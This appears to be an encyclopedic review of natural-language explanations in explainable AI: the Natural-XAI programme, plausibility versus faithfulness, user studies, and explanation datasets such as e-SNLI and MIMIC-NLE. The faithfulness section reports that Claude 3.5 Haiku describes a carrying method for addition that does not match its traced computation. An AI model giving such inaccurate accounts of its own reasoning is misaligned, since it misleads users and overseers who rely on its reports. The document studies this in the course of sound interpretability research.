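# Natural-language explanations in explainable AI: the Natural-XAI programme and the question of faithfulness

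## What a natural-language explanation of an AI decision is

A natural-language explanation is one or more free-form sentences that give the reason an AI model produced a particular output. If a self-driving car stops and the passenger asks why, the reply "I am stopping because there is a person crossing" is such an explanation. Research on these explanations is part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. In their 2021 tutorial *Natural-XAI* at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Camburu and Akata proposed that name for models that both learn from explanations in ordinary language and generate them.

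### Why a neural network's decision is hard to read

Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, they collect many correctly labelled reviews, then run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. To classify a new review, the software turns the words into numbers and passes these through many layers of simple operations to produce a score for each label. The numbers computed between input and output are the network's activations.

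Anyone with access to the model can print out its activations, but the printout doesn't show what they mean. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe the representations in such a network as "fully distributed as sets of activations", with no explainable states or labels. For example, there may be no single number that represents "the reviewer liked the acting". Camburu (2020), in her doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, notes that one could explain any prediction by writing out the full chain of functions that the network applied to the input. This explanation would be perfectly accurate but useless to a human. The chain is even longer in large language models, which perform billions of computations for every word they write, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

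An accurate neural network may still base its decisions on bad reasons. Camburu describes networks that predicted the outcomes of pneumonia patients far better than traditional methods did. In the training records, patients with a history of asthma died less often because doctors, knowing that asthmatics were at higher risk, treated them faster and watched them more closely. A hospital that used such a network to decide which patients could wait would have put asthmatics in danger.

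Explainable AI tries to explain a model's decision in a way that a person can follow and that matches what the model actually did. Patients and loan applicants could use these explanations to learn why a decision went against them, and doctors and judges could use them to decide when to rely on a system. Explanations can also help people repair a model. Camburu cites a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which people with no machine learning expertise, after seeing several explanations, could pick out the words to remove from a dataset to improve an untrustworthy classifier.

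### Five kinds of explanation

Camburu and Akata's tutorial lists five kinds of explanation and illustrates feature-based explanation with a sentence from a film review: "The plot was not interesting, but the actors were great." The same sentence can illustrate the other four if we assume that a model has labelled it positive.

A feature-based explanation rates the parts of the input by how much they mattered. The word "great" might get a large positive weight, while "not interesting" pulls the other way. Many methods require the weights to add up, so that

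w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = m(x) − m(b),

where m(x) is the model's output for the review x and m(b) is its output for a blank input b. Other methods return the smallest set of words that would produce the same output on their own.

These two approaches can disagree even about a trivial model, as Camburu shows with one she made up. It returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7. The smallest sufficient set is "nice" alone. Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over all the subsets of the other words, give 0.4 to "nice" and 0.3 to "good", because "good" would have counted if "nice" had been absent. Both answers are defensible, but neither includes the model's rule of checking for "nice" before "good", which is easy to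 put in a sentence.

Training-based explanations point to the past examples that most influenced the decision. For the film review, that might be a training review that panned a script and praised the cast. In a concept-based explanation, a person picks a high-level concept, such as praise for performances, and the method measures how much it contributes to the prediction. A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a formula, that imitates the original closely enough for people to study it instead. It might show that strong praise for any one element usually outweighs a complaint about another. Camburu doubts that a model simple enough to read can capture all the irregularities of a complicated one.

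A natural-language explanation of the same decision might read: "The reviewer found the plot dull but praised the actors more strongly, so the review is positive overall." Camburu and Akata call the five kinds complementary, and some systems combine them. Camburu describes a system by Park and colleagues that both marks image regions and writes a sentence. Training it on the two tasks together improved both outputs.

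Most feature-based methods are post-hoc, meaning they examine a finished model from outside and don't affect its predictions. Most natural-language explanations are self-explanations, generated by the model whose decision they explain. This is convenient, but Camburu warns that the biases that make a model worth explaining may also corrupt its explanations.

### Natural language inference

Many experiments on natural-language explanations use a task called natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, if the premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track" and the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard", the correct label is "contradiction".

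The standard collection of such pairs is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built with about 2,500 crowd workers and described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The workers read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs, spread evenly over the three labels.

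The labels depend on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without it, a boat sinking in the Pacific would not contradict a boat sinking in the Atlantic, and the dog could run on the track in the morning and in the yard at night. People do not always agree on the label. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about 57,000 of the pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98% of these pairs, but all five matched for only 58%.

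In this task, a model can also pick the correct label for bad reasons, so a correct label is weak evidence that it has compared the two sentences. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that a network given only the hypothesis, without the premise, picks the correct label 67% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Certain words give the answer away. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions.

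### What sets these explanations apart

For the pair about the dog, a crowd worker wrote this explanation: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." A highlight explanation of the same label would mark words in the two sentences, perhaps "track" and "yard", and leave the reader to work out the connection. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, defines highlights as subsets of the input. It uses the term "free-text explanations" for natural-language explanations, which are not limited to the words of the input or even to its medium, so a sentence can explain a decision about an image. The crowd worker's explanation relies on this freedom, because neither sentence in the pair mentions where race tracks usually are.

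An image caption is also free text, but it describes the image without giving a reason for a decision. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a western grebe, a water bird. A captioning system might call it "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", which would also fit a Laysan albatross. An explanation has to mention features that are both visible in the photograph and typical of the species, such as the grebe's red eye. A definition of the species would not be enough either, because it may list features that the photograph does not show.

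The chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, is harder to separate from an explanation, because an explanation can also come first. In a predict-then-explain arrangement, the model draws an answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y). In an explain-then-predict arrangement, it draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), which is exactly the form of a chain of thought. The two differ in purpose. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that researchers introduced the chain of thought mainly to make models more accurate. It can also serve as an explanation, but only to the extent that its steps led to the answer.

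An explanation of a model's decision is most easily confused with a justification of the correct answer. The worker who wrote about race tracks knew the label and gave a good reason for it without considering any model. Suppose that a network also answers "contradiction", but only because the word "yard" happened to appear in many false hypotheses during training. The worker's sentence still justifies the label, but it doesn't explain the network's answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that explanation datasets contain human justifications for the true label, so a model trained on them learns to write such justifications.

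Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection", which might refer to a high activation in one of the network's filters, from "justification", which might refer to a bird's red eyes. They chose to generate justifications because these would be more useful to people who are not experts in computer vision. Kim and colleagues use "rationalization" for an explanation that justifies a system's behaviour after the fact, rather than one based on the system's internal state.

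### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

A model's explanation of its answer can differ from the computation that produced it, even for simple addition. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's article, the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, which together give 95. Yet when a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught at school, adding the units and carrying the 1. This explanation is correct as arithmetic but does not match the computation that the researchers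 found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, so it cannot rule out a carrying step elsewhere, though the two paths already account for the answer.

Conversely, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may give a wrong answer with a faithful account of the faulty reasoning behind it. A developer would learn more from that account than from a convincing defence of the same mistake. They are more worried about convincing explanations that hide a lack of faithfulness, and cite studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

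Researchers can seldom trace a computation as closely as in the addition example, so they mostly test faithfulness by studying the model's behavior. They can give the model a counterfactual input, a changed version of the original, and check whether its explanations account for any change in the answer. They can also measure simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's outputs, for instance after reading its explanations.

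### From bird photographs to language models

Computer programs could explain their conclusions long before neural networks became widespread. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis, and these were readable because people had written them. A neural network has no such list of rules, so its explanations in words have to be produced another way.

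Hendricks and colleagues trained a network in 2016 to name the species of a bird in a photograph and generate a sentence describing the visible features that supported the name. As far as they knew, theirs was the first method to produce such visual explanations with deep networks. They trained it on descriptions of birds from 200 species because they had no human explanations to use. In 2018, Kim and colleagues released a dataset of human explanations, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation, in which people describe and justify what drivers do in nearly 7,000 videos. The same year, Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to the sentence pairs in SNLI.

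The name Natural-XAI followed in 2021. According to the abstract on ICML's *Natural-XAI* page, the aim is for models to learn from explanations of the correct labels during training and to explain their own predictions once in use. In ordinary training, a self-driving car's software receives examples of scenes in which it has to stop. Natural-XAI would add the reason, such as a red light ahead.

Large language models now write explanations of their answers on request. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. For all 18, the explanations helped other models predict how the model would answer related questions. They helped more than explanations written by outside models, which suggests that a model has some privileged access,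 an advantage over outside observers in describing its own workings. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2026) have begun to train models for faithfulness directly. They reward explanations that mention an inserted word or phrase if it changed the model's answer and omit it if it did not.

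## Camburu and Akata's argument for explanations in words

Under Camburu and Akata's definition, a Natural-XAI model both learns from explanations of the correct labels during training and explains its own predictions once in use, though a model could do either without the other.

In the tutorial's slides, a self-driving car tells its passenger that it is stopping for a person crossing. The passenger asks whether it would have stopped if nobody had been there. The car answers that it would not, because this crossing has no traffic light, but that it always slows down before a crossing.

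One can set out Camburu and Akata's case for building such models as four premises:

1. People make poor use of the explanations that existing tools give them.
2. Explanations written by people already have the features that other people look for in an explanation.
3. An explanation gives a model more to learn from than a label does.
4. Explanations in words make it easy to ask follow-up questions.

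Premise 3 is a reason to train models on explanations. The others are reasons to give explanations to users.

### How people use existing explanations

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from Kaur, Nori and colleagues' *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), which examines how data scientists use two popular tools. Both chart how much each feature of a case, such as a person's age or education, adds to a model's prediction. One displays a generalized additive model, whose score is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, so each feature's contribution can be plotted separately. The other, SHAP, computes Shapley values for a more complicated model. The models in the study used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

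Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the exercise and watched 11 data scientists work through it. For instance, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 showed any suspicion about this. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

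The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and asked them what the axes of the charts meant. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6% described the score axis accurately, compared with 1.9% for the other two kinds of chart. About half of the answers showed no understanding. The researchers had deliberately rearranged the feature names in the charts shown to 97 of the participants, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in either group voiced suspicions, and about two thirds of all participants leaned towards putting the model into use.

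It is less clear that sentences would have served these people better. Kaur and colleagues tested only charts of tabular data, and part of the trouble was that people trusted them too readily. One participant looked at a rearranged chart and concluded that a college education, a full-time private job and marriage pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". A fluent but wrong sentence would have given this participant such a story without the work of interpreting a chart. But some participants complained that the charts left all the interpretation to them. "This is not an explanation system. It's a visualization," said one. A sentence at least makes a claim that readers can understand, which they have to do before they can doubt it.

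An explanation that people understand may still not help them make better decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested decisions directly by giving 300 people, recruited online, 50 short descriptions of individuals each. Half of the participants judged whether a criminal defendant had reoffended within two years, and the other half judged whether a person had a high income. Within each half, one group worked alone, another saw an AI prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. Guessing would have been right half the time.

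On the income task, people with an AI prediction were more accurate than people working alone, whether or not they saw an explanation. Adding the explanation made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither the predictions nor the explanations made a significant difference. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not make them significantly better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations.

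These explanations were if-then rules known as anchors, though Camburu and Akata describe them as feature-based. An anchor is a condition on a few features that settles the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. Such a rule is already close to a sentence. For a defendant, it might be "if there are more than three prior offences, predict reoffending". Alufaisan and colleagues chose anchors because an earlier experiment had shown that people could use them to predict a model's outputs quickly and accurately. The participants could therefore probably read the explanations, but their decisions were still no better. This is some evidence that making an explanation readable is not enough.

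*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, describes similar results from other experiments. In one case, researchers found that feature-based explanations improved neither people's accuracy nor their agreement with the model. The review also reports a finding that explanations made decisions worse when the AI was wrong.

A defender of explanations in sentences can reply that an anchor gives a condition but not the reason it matters. In a later talk, *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu stresses that sentences can supply reasoning and background knowledge that the input lacks. Readers could compare that reasoning with their own knowledge of the case. In addition, Alufaisan and colleagues designed their experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

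Only an experiment with natural-language explanations (NLEs) could settle the matter, and Camburu and Akata call for one. Their slide has the note "Replicate with NLEs" beside the two user studies. Camburu's later talk still lists user studies among the future directions. Because Camburu and Akata regard the kinds of explanation as complementary, they need to show only that sentences help with something that charts and rules do not, and neither study tested that.

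### What people expect of an explanation

Premise 2 relies on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller complains that most researchers in explainable AI follow their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who build a model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

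Miller draws four main findings from this literature. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they do not name the alternative. They rarely expect a complete list of causes and instead pick one or two, with some bias. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also treat explaining as a social exchange, in which the explainer allows for what the listener already believes.

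Miller illustrates the findings with an imaginary program that identifies arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle. Spiders and beetles differ in their legs, eyes and wings, but the program mentions only that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. When the user points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, the program replies that it classifies only arthropods.

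Camburu and Akata infer that explanations collected from people would have these features by default. One of their examples from e-SNLI shows the selectivity. The premise describes a laughing child in a yellow swing and a dark-haired woman in pink and coral trousers behind her, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The crowd worker ignored the colours, the hair and the laughter and wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Camburu and Akata add that people can adapt a sentence to their audience's vocabulary and use it to tell a story or express uncertainty.

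However, Miller notes that an explanation can be a social exchange without being in natural language. His imaginary program answers one question by highlighting the eight legs on the picture. A chart could also compare a spider with a beetle and show only their legs. The best argument for sentences here is the practical one that a model might learn these features from many examples of human writing, whereas a chart's designer has to build in each one deliberately.

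Crowd workers choose among the reasons for the correct label, so a model that imitates them may give reasons other than its own for its answer. The social side of explanation is also hard to learn from their explanations, because they write for no particular listener. Premise 2 therefore supports the claim that people will find the model's explanations natural, and so plausible, but gives little reason to think they are faithful.

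### What a model could learn from explanations

A label in natural language inference picks out one of three options, so it carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, while a sentence can carry far more. In one e-SNLI example, the premise is about a man leaning over a pickup truck and the hypothesis is that a man is touching a truck. The label "entailment" is consistent with many bad rules, such as "choose entailment whenever both sentences mention a truck". The explanation, that leaning over the truck implies touching it, identifies the relevant relation between the two sentences.

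Camburu and Akata observe that people do not learn from labelled examples alone. Their more specific motive is that explaining a trained model may reveal that it relies on a misleading pattern in its training data, but there is no general method for making it stop. Researchers usually have to devise a fix for each task. A model that learned from the reasons for the correct answers in the first place might arrive at a better way of deciding.

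Not all the information in a sentence is useful, since some of it reflects only the writer's choice of words. One part of a network might also learn to produce the sentence while another part keeps using the misleading pattern to choose the label. Against these objections, Camburu and Akata cite two early experiments as evidence that explanations can improve a model's performance, one by Rajani and colleagues on commonsense questions and one by Atanasova and colleagues on fact-checking.

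### Asking follow-up questions

One of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study wanted to respond to the charts and asked, "can the tool follow up?" Camburu and Akata expect that users who can question and argue with a system will trust it more and may make better decisions. They cite Druzdzel, who wrote in 1996 that the insight people gain from such an interaction matters even more than the system's recommendation. They also cite Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, who say that trying to explain something can improve a person's understanding even if the person never reaches the correct explanation.

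Akata, who gave the second part of the tutorial, on computer vision, has argued for explanations in words using photographs of birds. In an example from an earlier talk, *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (Akata, 2020), a user asks what kind of bird a picture shows. The system answers that it is a cardinal because it has a red body, a red beak and a black face. The user asks why it is not a vermilion flycatcher, another red bird, and the system replies that the bird in the picture lacks black wings. Miller says people want this kind of comparison.

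Akata's slides also show how such a system can check its sentences against the picture. It generates several candidate sentences, splits each into phrases such as "red bird" and "red beak", finds the best match for each phrase in the image, and scores how well the phrases fit. If the bird has a red beak, a sentence that mentions a red beak should score higher than one that mentions a black beak. The check helps to make the sentence true of the bird, but it does not show that the beak influenced the system's choice of species.

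The same talk describes a way to fit explanations to the listener, which Akata developed with Corona and Alaniz. A program that plays the speaker receives two pictures of birds and must name one attribute that identifies the target picture. A simulated listener then guesses which picture it is, and the speaker scores +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. Some listeners have a handicap, such as colour-blindness, which the speaker can discover only from its results. After each round k, the speaker updates a numerical summary of the listener,

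hₖ = LSTM(hₖ₋₁, oₖ),

where an LSTM is a network that processes a sequence step by step, and oₖ is a list of zeros except for the score, +1 or −1, in the position of the attribute just used. From this summary and the next two pictures, the speaker estimates how well each attribute will work. With a colour-blind listener, it can learn to mention a cone-shaped beak instead of a red one. Akata concludes that such a method would allow explainable AI systems to tailor their explanations to particular users. The experiment is still far from a conversation with a person, since the messages are single attributes and the listeners are programs.

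Camburu and Akata concede that other forms of explanation could be interactive too, and claim only that using natural language throughout may make this easier. A more serious worry is that each new answer is another self-explanation, which may be as unfaithful as the one before. In Authaler's profile *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions* (2021), Akata compares questioning an AI system to questioning a witness in court to see whether the witness is consistent, but a consistent witness can still be wrong. Follow-up questions do, however, produce more claims to test. In the tutorial, the car's answer is that it would not have stopped if nobody had been crossing. An engineer could test this by removing the person from a recording of the scene and running the software again to see whether the car still stops.

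European law requires similar information. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after failing an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for such a check must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Providing an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A convincing sentence that did not match the actual procedure would presumably fail this standard too. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision with serious effects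 on a person. An amendment in summer 2026 left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). It postponed the rules for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The postponed obligations are in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 86 is elsewhere in the Act. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already, though it may have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems also apply.

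### Four problems they left open

Camburu and Akata present the promise of Natural-XAI together with four challenges. The most basic is faithfulness, because a model may learn to write correct explanations regardless of how it reaches its answers. This affects every premise about users, since people who believe an unfaithful explanation may trust a system too much or too little. *Can AI Models Give Us Correct, Faithful, and Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, 2023) warns that such a model could dangerously influence their decisions. The tutorial offers partial remedies. Researchers can design models so that the answer has to pass through the explanation, measure how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, or look for contradictions, as when a model justifies one answer by saying that dogs are animals and another by saying that they are not.

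Another challenge is that explanations take time and money to collect, so a developer may have many labelled examples but few or no explanations to go with them. Camburu and Akata cite 2020 work by Narang and colleagues as evidence that a model can learn to explain under these conditions. They also suggest asking people for explanations at the same time as labels. This may make the labels more accurate, presumably because people think harder about an answer when they have to give a reason for it.

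Automatic evaluation is difficult because two good explanations of the same answer may have few words in common. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, measures how far a text shares words and phrases with a reference text. On e-SNLI, explanations written by a model scored higher on BLEU than explanations written by people, so a high score does not show that an explanation is good. Kayser and colleagues compared a range of automatic scores with human judgements in 2021 and found little correlation. Developers who want to know whether their model's explanations are correct therefore still need people to read them, although readers can judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

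The last challenge Camburu and Akata raise is whether a model could generate explanations for tasks where nobody knows the reasons, and they leave the question open. Crowd workers can say why a premise contradicts a hypothesis, but in scientific discovery a model may find a pattern that no person has explained. For example, it might learn to predict which molecules will kill a bacterium from laboratory results that chemists cannot account for. The model would have no human explanations to learn from, and no expert could recognise a correct one on sight.

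## Explanations written by people as training data

To train a model to explain its answers in sentences, researchers need thousands of example explanations, and most have paid people to write them. The largest collection of free-text explanations in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review is e-SNLI, which Camburu and colleagues made by adding explanations to the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs in SNLI.

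### How crowd workers wrote e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and wrote an explanation of the label. In one pair, the premise was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis was "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the label was "contradiction". The worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

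Before writing, workers had to highlight the words they considered essential to the label. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence, and for an entailment, at least one in the premise. For a neutral pair, they could mark only words in the hypothesis, which helped prevent them from confusing the two sentences. The explanation had to contain at least half of the highlighted words plus some other words, because a list of keywords does not show how they are connected. Checks in the browser blocked explanations of fewer than three words and exact copies of the premise or hypothesis.

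These checks could not catch explanations that were grammatical but gave no reason. Some workers just pasted the two sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, searched the whole dataset for explanations that closely matched one, and had workers redo the 11% that did.

They also graded 1,000 random explanations by hand, scoring each k/n if it gave k of the n required reasons. The error rate was 9.62% overall, with 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments. Entailments were harder to explain fully because workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, whereas one reason was enough for the other labels. Workers had an incentive to be brief and often stopped after one reason. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also repeats most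 of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

Even after the filtering, the explanations largely follow 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. Wiegreffe and Marasović do not regard this as a fault in itself, because similar questions may naturally have similar answers in form. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, complains that the explanations vary too much for a program to score a model's sentences against them. Where a pair has three explanations, the longest averages about 18 words and the shortest about nine. Both can be true, because workers may use the same sentence patterns but give different reasons and different amounts of detail.

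Wiegreffe and Marasović also worry that a model could learn the habits of a few prolific writers, and they cite Camburu and colleagues' figure of 860 explanations per worker on average. That figure cannot be right for the published dataset, because 6,325 workers would then have written about 5.4 million explanations, roughly nine times as many as e-SNLI contains. The true average is probably closer to 100.

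### Other datasets

Researchers have since collected explanations for several other tasks. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-X, on questions about photographs, and ACT-X, on the activities that photographs show. CoS-E, introduced in *Explain Yourself!* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019), covers common-sense questions. VCR, described in *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), contains questions about scenes from films. Kim and colleagues' BDD-X covers driving. The explanations in MIMIC-NLE, described in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022), come from hospital reports.

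| Dataset | Task | Size | Source of the explanations | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Label a pair of sentences | About 570,000 pairs | Crowd workers who saw the label | Incomplete reasons, mostly for entailment |
| VQA-X | Answer a question about a photograph | 32,886 question-answer pairs, 41,817 explanations | Crowd workers who saw the answer | Many explanations are trivial |
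| ACT-X | Name the activity in a photograph | 18,030 photographs, 54,090 explanations | Crowd workers who saw the activity's name | Workers justified a label they had not chosen |
| BDD-X | Describe and justify a driver's actions | 6,984 videos, over 26,000 actions | Crowd workers posing as driving instructors | Writers did not know the drivers' reasons |
| CoS-E | Answer a common-sense question | 8,560 questions, later 10,962 | Crowd workers who saw the answer | Little quality control |
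| VCR | Answer a question about a film scene and pick the reason | 290,000 questions, 110,000 scenes | Crowd workers who also wrote the question and answer | The text alone often gives away the reason |
| MIMIC-NLE | Diagnose a chest X-ray | 38,003 explanations | Rules that extract sentences from radiologists' reports | Some reasons are not visible in the scan |

Some answers are hard to explain, such as why a banana is yellow, so for VQA-X Park and colleagues chose questions that, by an earlier estimate, a person must be at least nine years old to answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers, so a model that memorised one reason per question would fail on one of them. According to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an earlier version of the work, workers wrote each explanation by completing a clause after the word "because". In *e-ViL*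 (2021), Kayser, Camburu and colleagues still found many trivial explanations in the dataset. One justifies the answer "surfing" with "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard", which a worker could have written without seeing the photograph.

CoS-E uses the same highlight-then-write procedure as e-SNLI but with fewer rules and one worker per question. Many of its explanations are sensible. To explain why people could not understand a drunk man with slurred speech, a worker wrote, "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking." But the sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different questions, probably because one worker kept pasting it. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that some researchers consider the dataset unusable. Rajani and colleagues concede that many explanations remained noisy after their checks, though they found them good enough to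 train a language model.

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues avoided the problem of scoring free text by turning VCR into a multiple-choice test. A model first picks one of four answers and then one of four reasons. The wrong options are correct responses to other questions, which a program assigned by maximising the total of

Wᵢⱼ = log P_rel(qᵢ, rⱼ) + λ log(1 − P_sim(rᵢ, rⱼ)).

P_rel estimates how relevant response rⱼ is to question qᵢ, P_sim estimates how similar it is to the correct response rᵢ, and λ sets the balance between the two. A good wrong option sounds relevant but isn't also correct. Each response serves once as the correct option and three times as a wrong one, so its wording alone should not reveal whether it is correct. A language model given only the four reasons picked the correct one 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. However, a model can often match a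 reason to an answer without the picture. When the language model was also given the question and the correct answer, but not the picture, it reached 64.5%. The best model that used the picture reached 67.3%, and people reached 93%.

For BDD-X, workers who knew American driving rules watched dashcam videos about 40 seconds long. They wrote what the driver did in one box ("The car is moving into the left lane") and why in another ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). Two workers annotated each of 998 videos. In 72% of these, their action counts differed by less than three, which is a loose standard for videos that average three or four actions. Their justifications for the same video were far more similar than justifications taken from random videos.

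Radiologists explain their findings as part of their job, so Kayser and colleagues were able to build the MIMIC-NLE dataset from 227,827 existing reports. Phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for" often signal an explanation. The researchers used a program called CheXbert to identify which of 14 findings each sentence mentioned, and 12 rules to determine which finding was the evidence and which was the diagnosis. For example, consolidation, in which fluid replaces the air in part of a lung, counts as evidence for pneumonia.

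One of the MIMIC-NLE researchers checked 100 extracted sentences and found 92% correct, but this measures only whether the rules had correctly linked evidence to diagnosis. A clinician who saw 50 of the scans gave the radiologists' explanations an average of 3.2 out of 5. The clinician sometimes disagreed with the radiologist, who may have known more about the patient, and some explanations described a change since an earlier scan that the clinician could not see. *WeNLEX* (2026) reports that about 15% of the explanations have no evidence label, either because the sentence gives no evidence or because CheXbert does not recognise it. The paper still describes MIMIC-NLE as the only such dataset for chest X-rays known to its authors.

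### Building a dataset by merging two others

Every premise in SNLI is the caption of a photograph. Researchers had already replaced the captions with the photographs to make a new task, in which a model decides whether a sentence is true of a picture. *e-ViL* added explanations from e-SNLI to this task to create e-SNLI-VE, which was the largest dataset of explanations for tasks that combine pictures and text.

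A label that is correct for a caption can be wrong for the photograph, because the photograph shows more than the caption mentions. Given the caption "A man and woman getting married", the hypothesis that the couple are inside a church is neutral. Another caption of the same photograph mentions an open-air wedding, so the hypothesis contradicts the picture. The researchers checked a sample of 535 pairs by hand and found that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong. They rated 36% of the merged explanations as poor, 22% as acceptable and 42% as good, counting any explanation of a wrong label as poor.

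They then applied four filters to the training data, with these results:

| Stage | Training pairs | Wrong labels | Poor explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged data | 529,505 | 19.3% | 35.7% |
| After the false-neutral filter | 481,479 | 13.0% | 31.3% |
| After the keyword filter | 459,353 | 13.4% | 28.0% |
| After the uncertainty filter | 429,774 | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| After the similarity filter | 401,717 | 12.8% | 25.2% |

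The false-neutral filter used the five captions that come with each photograph. A language inference model compared each caption with the hypothesis and gave scores for entailment and contradiction. If the five entailment scores or the five contradiction scores added up to more than 2.0, the researchers discarded the neutral pair. This reduced the share of wrong neutral labels in the sample from 39% to 24%.

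The keyword filter removed explanations containing terms such as "synonym" or "rephrasing", which referred to the wording of the old caption. It removed 4.6% of the pairs, and every explanation it caught in the hand-checked sample was poor. The uncertainty filter removed pairs for which the model's scores varied widely between captions, and it lowered the share of poor explanations for contradictions by 5.1 percentage points. The similarity filter removed pairs whose caption and hypothesis were nearly identical, since their explanations tended to repeat both sentences. It lowered the share of poor explanations for entailments by 4.2 percentage points.

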